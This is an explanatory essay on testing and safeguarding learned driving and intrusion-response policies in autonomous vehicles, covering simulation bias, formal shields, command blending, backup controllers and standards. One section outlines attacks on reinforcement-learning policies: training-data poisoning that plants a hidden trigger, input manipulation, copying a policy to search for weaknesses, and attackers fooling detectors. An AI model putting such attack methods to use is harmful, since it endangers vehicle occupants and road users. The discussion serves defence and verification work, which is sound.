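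Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out a problem that would make the policy fail in 1 in 100 real cases. The expected failure rate on the road is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, even after a million perfect simulated runs. Only better knowledge of the simulator, or tests outside it, can reduce this part of the risk.

Simulations can also contain the wrong mix of situations. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately filled a simulated motorway with aggressive drivers, because ordinary traffic would have produced too few collisions to study. They then corrected the result:

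r = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I is 1 if test case xᵢ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, p is how common the case is in recorded human driving, and q is how common it is in the simulation. If a sudden cut-in is 100 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a collision caused by one counts as a hundredth of a collision.

This correction can reverse the ranking of two policies. With the same fixed safeguard, a driving policy that could change lanes had 106 collisions in 15,000 rounds, compared with 66 for one that stayed in its lane. After the correction, the lane-changing policy had the lower rate, at 2.2 collisions per million kilometres compared with 4.1. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the policy choosing emptier lanes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the driving data and on the assumption that simulated drivers resemble real ones.

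No such correction exists for an attacker who adapts. Suppose a response policy fails against 1 in 1,000 variants of an attack. It has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random trials without a failure. An attacker with a copy of the policy could try 10,000 variants, almost certainly find one that works, and then use it every time. The failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 100% without any change to the policy.

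Random trials are still useful for faults, because faults such as sensor wear aren't aimed at the policy's weaknesses. For attacks, engineers also need tests in which a simulated attacker searches for the policy's worst case. If that attacker finds no weakness, another with more time or different methods still might.

### Small tables and large networks

Some policies are small enough to check completely. Yoon and colleagues' agent has only 16 possible combinations of input and response, which an engineer could review in an afternoon. The THeMIS table is larger, but software could still check it against written rules in moments.

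The same check also works for the THeMIS agent that uses a neural network. Its inputs are a limited list of on/off settings, so engineers can run the network once for each combination and record its choices. If the agent sometimes picks actions at random, they have to turn that off or check every action it might pick.

RAIL's driving policy cannot be tested on every possible input because it receives continuous measurements. Its lidar alone has 72 beams, and dividing each beam's range into only ten distance bands would give 10⁷² combinations, far more than any computer could test.

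Engineers can sometimes prove a property for a range of inputs at once. Suppose a simple network brakes whenever the score 3x − 2y is above zero. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the network brakes for every combination of x and y in those ranges.

In a network with many layers, these bounds can become too wide to be useful. For example, x − x is always zero, but software that treats the two copies of x as separate numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A bound that includes zero leaves open whether the network will fail to brake. More exact calculations give narrower bounds but take longer.

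RAIL's shield selector is much easier to check than its driving policy, because it has only three inputs. In the earlier example, each shield has a weight of 3 on its own warning sign and zero on the others. Engineers might want the braking shield whenever the collision sign is at least 0.8 and the other two are at most 0.2. In the worst case, the signs are exactly at these limits, so braking scores 2.4 and each of the other shields scores 0.6. Braking always scores highest within the limits, but the selector chooses at random according to the scores, so it would pick another shield in up to 25% of cases. To guarantee braking, a designer would have to remove the randomness.

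A complete check covers only the step from input to response. A policy with the correct response to "flooding" can pass the check and still respond wrongly if the detector reports flooding when a wheel is slipping.

### What a formal shield proves

If engineers can block a network's dangerous outputs, they don't have to verify the whole network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) generate a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can react. Software uses these to calculate the states in which the agent can always stay safe, whatever the modelled surroundings do. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent in those states. It can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action after it chooses.

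A car approaching a stationary obstacle in a grid world shows how this works. At each step, the car can change its speed by one or keep it, and then moves that many cells. Stopping from speed v takes

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

free cells. Suppose the car has a speed of 3 and there are five free cells ahead:

| Action | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
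| Accelerate to 4 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Stay at 3 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Brake to 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Staying at 3 makes a collision unavoidable in a later step. A rule that forbade only immediate collisions would allow it. The shield prevents the collision however badly the agent has learned, and it also works during training.

The proof holds only if the model and the measurements are accurate. If the brakes act one step late, the car moves three cells instead of two, leaving two free cells when it needs three to stop. The car can also run out of room if the sensor reports six free cells when there are only four. The shield then lets the car keep its speed of 3, which leaves it one free cell when it needs three.

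This is a serious limitation for a response policy, because it acts when a sensor, the brakes or the network may be faulty. Designers can include such faults in the model. If the brakes might act one step late, a car travelling at a speed of 3 would need six free cells instead of three, so it would have to slow down earlier. The more faults the model includes, the more cautious the car becomes, and in dense traffic it may have no safe action left.

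Some rules for a car's computers need much less modelling. Enforcing "Never restart the brake controller while the car is moving" requires only a reliable speed measurement and a check that every restart command must pass. Such a rule can prevent a dangerous response, but it doesn't prove that the remaining responses will stop an attack.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, the preprint that presents RAIL, uses the word "shield" more loosely. It cites formal shielding as a way to guarantee limits even when the model is wrong. This overstates Alshiekh and colleagues' method, because their proof no longer applies if the real surroundings do something the model excludes. The preprint offers no such proof for RAIL's own shields, but its researchers plan to add formal safety limits.

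### How blending can lose the guarantee

Even a formally verified shield would not make RAIL's final command safe, because RAIL mixes the shield's command with the driving policy's. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the car avoids it by steering at least 6 degrees to either side. The driving policy steers 10 degrees left, the shield steers 10 degrees right, and each has half the authority. With left as negative, the result is

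0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0 degrees,

so the car drives straight at the obstacle. Both original commands were safe. The mixture is safe only if the shield has at most 20% or at least 80% of the authority.

The problem arises because the safe commands have a gap between them. When safe commands form one unbroken range, a mixture of any two is also safe. For example, if any deceleration between 2 and 4 m/s² avoids a collision, mixing 2 and 4 always gives a safe value.

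An unsafe command from the driving policy can still make the combined command unsafe. In the earlier example, where the policy accelerates while the shield brakes, the car reaches the required deceleration of 2 m/s² only if the shield has at least 75% of the authority.

To keep the guarantee, the car could carry out the shield's command in full whenever the policy's command is unsafe, or it could check the mixed command and fall back on the shield's full command if that check fails. The check has to come after any smoothing or limit on how quickly the steering can change, since these can also make a safe command unsafe. In the August abstract, Wasif and colleagues still describe gradual mixing and mention no such check.

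Responses on the vehicle's network avoid this particular problem, because a car can't half-restart a control unit.

### A simple backup controller

Engineers can monitor a learned policy and switch to a simple backup controller when necessary, instead of proving that the policy is safe. The backup might only keep the lane and brake. It doesn't have to drive well, but it has to work from the moment it takes over, so the monitor must switch while the vehicle still has enough space to brake.

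Cao and colleagues tested a version of this, based on a rule from Intel and Mobileye. A monitor compares the distance to the vehicle ahead with

d = vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f).

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, Δt is the reaction time, and a is how hard the car might accelerate before it reacts. The braking rates are b for the car and b_f for the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 27 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with Δt at 0.75 seconds and a at 1.4 m/s², the minimum distance is about 28 metres, and the backup brakes hard if the gap is any shorter.

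With this backup, the car still had 61 collisions in 15,000 rounds of up to 30 seconds. The formula assumes that the danger comes from a vehicle already ahead in the same lane. Even if it is correct for that case, it can fail when a driver suddenly cuts in from the next lane and then brakes, as the simulated drivers also did.

Cao and colleagues' safeguard learns when to take over. At each step, it simulates possible futures up to nine seconds ahead and estimates the reward for continuing with the current driving policy and for each alternative. It takes over if the best alternative's estimated reward is more than 1 point higher than the current policy's.

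The designers set a single threshold for when the safeguard takes over, but the reduction in crash probability it requires depends on how soon the crash would happen. The vehicle earns 5 points for each safe step and nothing after a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95. Twelve safe steps are worth about 46 points, while a crash after two steps leaves only 9.75. For a crash that close, the safeguard takes over if it can lower the probability by about 3 percentage points. A crash in the twelfth step would reduce the total by only 2.8 points, so the safeguard must be able to lower the probability by about 35 percentage points.

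They tested the learned safeguard against fixed ones in three settings, each with 15,000 rounds per safeguard:

| Driving policy | Emergency actions | Collisions, fixed safeguard | Collisions, learned safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km, fixed | Interventions per 1,000 km, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | Braking | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Stays in lane | Braking and steering | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
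| Changes lanes | Braking and steering | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

Overall, collisions fell 25%, from 233 to 175. The difference of seven in the first row could easily be chance, but the overall difference is harder to explain that way. The learned safeguard also intervened much less often. This comparison is better evidence for learning than a comparison with random choice, because the fixed safeguards were serious alternatives.

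However, the learned safeguard estimates other drivers' behaviour with the same kind of driver model that controlled the simulated traffic. Real drivers may behave in ways that no setting of this model can reproduce.

The safeguard can also take over only when the car is already closer than the fixed rule's minimum distance, so it can skip or replace one of that rule's interventions but can't intervene earlier. This reduces unnecessary braking but loses whatever the fixed rule guarantees. A response policy could instead let the learned part intervene earlier, with a fixed rule that can always override it. This would keep the guarantee but cause more interventions.

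A backup controller also needs sensors, power and a connection to the brakes that the same fault or attack can't disable. If both controllers use the same false distance measurement, switching between them doesn't help.

### Attacks on the policy itself

An attacker may try to manipulate the policy as well as the vehicle. Demontis and colleagues, who review 86 studies on the security of reinforcement learning, distinguish attacks during training from attacks on a finished agent. For a response policy, the possibilities include:

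| Attacker's access | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Can alter training data, rewards or code | The policy learns to ignore one particular attack |
| Can alter the finished policy's inputs | The car stops needlessly or fails to respond |
| Can observe inputs and responses | The attacker copies the policy and searches the copy for weaknesses |

Ordinary tests may not reveal the first kind of attack. If a hidden weakness appears only when a 20-bit pattern is present, a random test has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, and three thousand such tests have only a 0.3% chance. Engineers would also have to control who can change the training data and inspect the data for unusual patterns.

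Demontis and colleagues note that researchers have tested reinforcement learning against only some of the known attacks on image classifiers and similar systems. They also write that companies such as Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning in their self-driving cars, but that claim is about driving in general, not the response to faults and attacks.

One defence is to check for unusual activity inside the policy's network. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway, then made small changes to its measurements of nearby vehicles. Their three attacks forced the agent to keep braking, keep accelerating or keep changing lanes. Their detector, trained only on normal driving, monitored the values in the network's two hidden layers. When these were unusual, it selected a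 "failsafe" action that represented stopping in the emergency lane.

The researchers compared eleven detection methods on 1,000 normal samples and 1,000 from each attack. They scored the methods on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Eight methods scored 1.00, after rounding, on all three of the strongest attacks, and the lowest score was 0.90. A detector using one of the best methods prevented most of the crashes that the attacks otherwise caused.

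This result is less impressive because the detector was set to allow frequent false alarms in the crash test, and a car that stops often will avoid many crashes anyway. Pintor and colleagues allowed 10% false alarms and ended the drive at the first alarm. A drive could last up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, only 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, of normal 40-step drives would finish without one.

The near-perfect scores suggest that a stricter setting could have caught most of the attacks with far fewer false alarms. But 1,000 normal samples are too few to measure such a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If one sample in 10,000 came from an attack and the detector caught every attack, p might still be only about 3%. In the invented example, that would be high enough to justify isolating a control unit, but not stopping in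 a motorway lane.

The attacks were new to the detector, which strengthens the test, but they were designed only to fool the driving policy. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both. Pintor and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which attackers bypassed ten detection methods. The simulation also ended when the car was supposed to stop, so it didn't test whether the car could reach the emergency lane through traffic.

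### Whether the policy should keep learning

Attackers change their methods, parts wear out, and software updates alter what normal traffic looks like. A policy that keeps learning in the car could adapt to these changes, while a fixed policy may become less suitable over time. RAIL's shield selector is built to improve while it operates, using human takeovers as feedback.

The argument against updating the policy is that every change weakens the earlier evidence. The 2,995 successful trials apply only to the version that engineers tested. If the policy changes each week, they would have to repeat the 50 to 100 hours of simulation each week, or show that the change was too small to matter. A complete check of RAIL's selector would also be out of date as soon as its weights changed.

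Real attacks are also too rare for an agent to learn much from them. With the detector in the example, a car would experience about 310 alarms for each real attack, and there might never be confirmation of which alarm was real. Kurunathan and colleagues report that their agent became more confident as it learned, but an agent can also become more confident in a mistake. To test whether its confidence is justified, engineers would have to compare it with the outcomes. If it is justified, about 30 of every 1,000 decisions made with 97% confidence should be wrong.

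If a system learns in the car, attackers can influence what it learns. Suppose an intruder resumes an attack each time REACT restarts the affected control unit. REACT would count each restart as a failure and lower the rating of that response, so it might avoid restarting the unit in a later attack where a restart would have worked. REACT's random factors don't prevent an attacker from causing failures on purpose.

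Learning away from the road avoids most of these problems. Demontis and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data and needs no dangerous experiments. But the recordings show only the results of responses that cars used. If no car isolated a particular unit on a motorway, the data can't show what would have happened. Engineers could try that response in a simulator, or run a new policy silently in cars, recording what it would have done without letting it control them. A silent test can reveal unnecessary responses, but it can't show whether a response would have worked, because the car never carries it out.

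Limited learning in the car may also be acceptable. Engineers could let RAIL's selector adjust its weights only within fixed limits and check the least favourable combination before release. If the zero weights in the example stayed at zero and each weight of 3 could vary between 2.5 and 3.5, the lowest braking score would be 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, and the highest score for another shield would be 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. Braking would therefore remain the most likely choice. No comparably simple check exists for a driving network with thousands of changing parameters.

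### Safety standards for AI in vehicles

The main standards document on this subject is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on safety requirements, training data, design, testing and monitoring in operation. Manufacturers who follow it should connect their evidence in a safety argument.

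ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough, as when the Cruise robotaxi wrongly classified a collision as a side impact. A learned response policy can have both problems. A memory error might corrupt its parameters, or intact parameters might lead it to restart a control unit at the wrong moment.

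A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity, including the response to incidents after a car goes on sale. It requires manufacturers to analyse threats and risks. Hamad and colleagues point out that the usual methods for this analysis list attacks and preventive measures but don't cover how a vehicle should react during an attack. The manufacturer would have to cover that reaction in its own safety argument.

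ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a general failure rate that every AI system must meet, and it isn't written specifically for reinforcement learning. The manufacturer has to choose a target, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 attacks, and justify both the number and the test. It also has to monitor whether its assumptions still hold. Suppose it approved the response policy for a detector that wrongly flags 3% of normal windows, and later finds from fleet records that the rate is 6%. The probability that an alarm is genuine would fall from 0.32% to about 0.16%, and the manufacturer would have to reconsider its response thresholds even if the policy hadn't changed.
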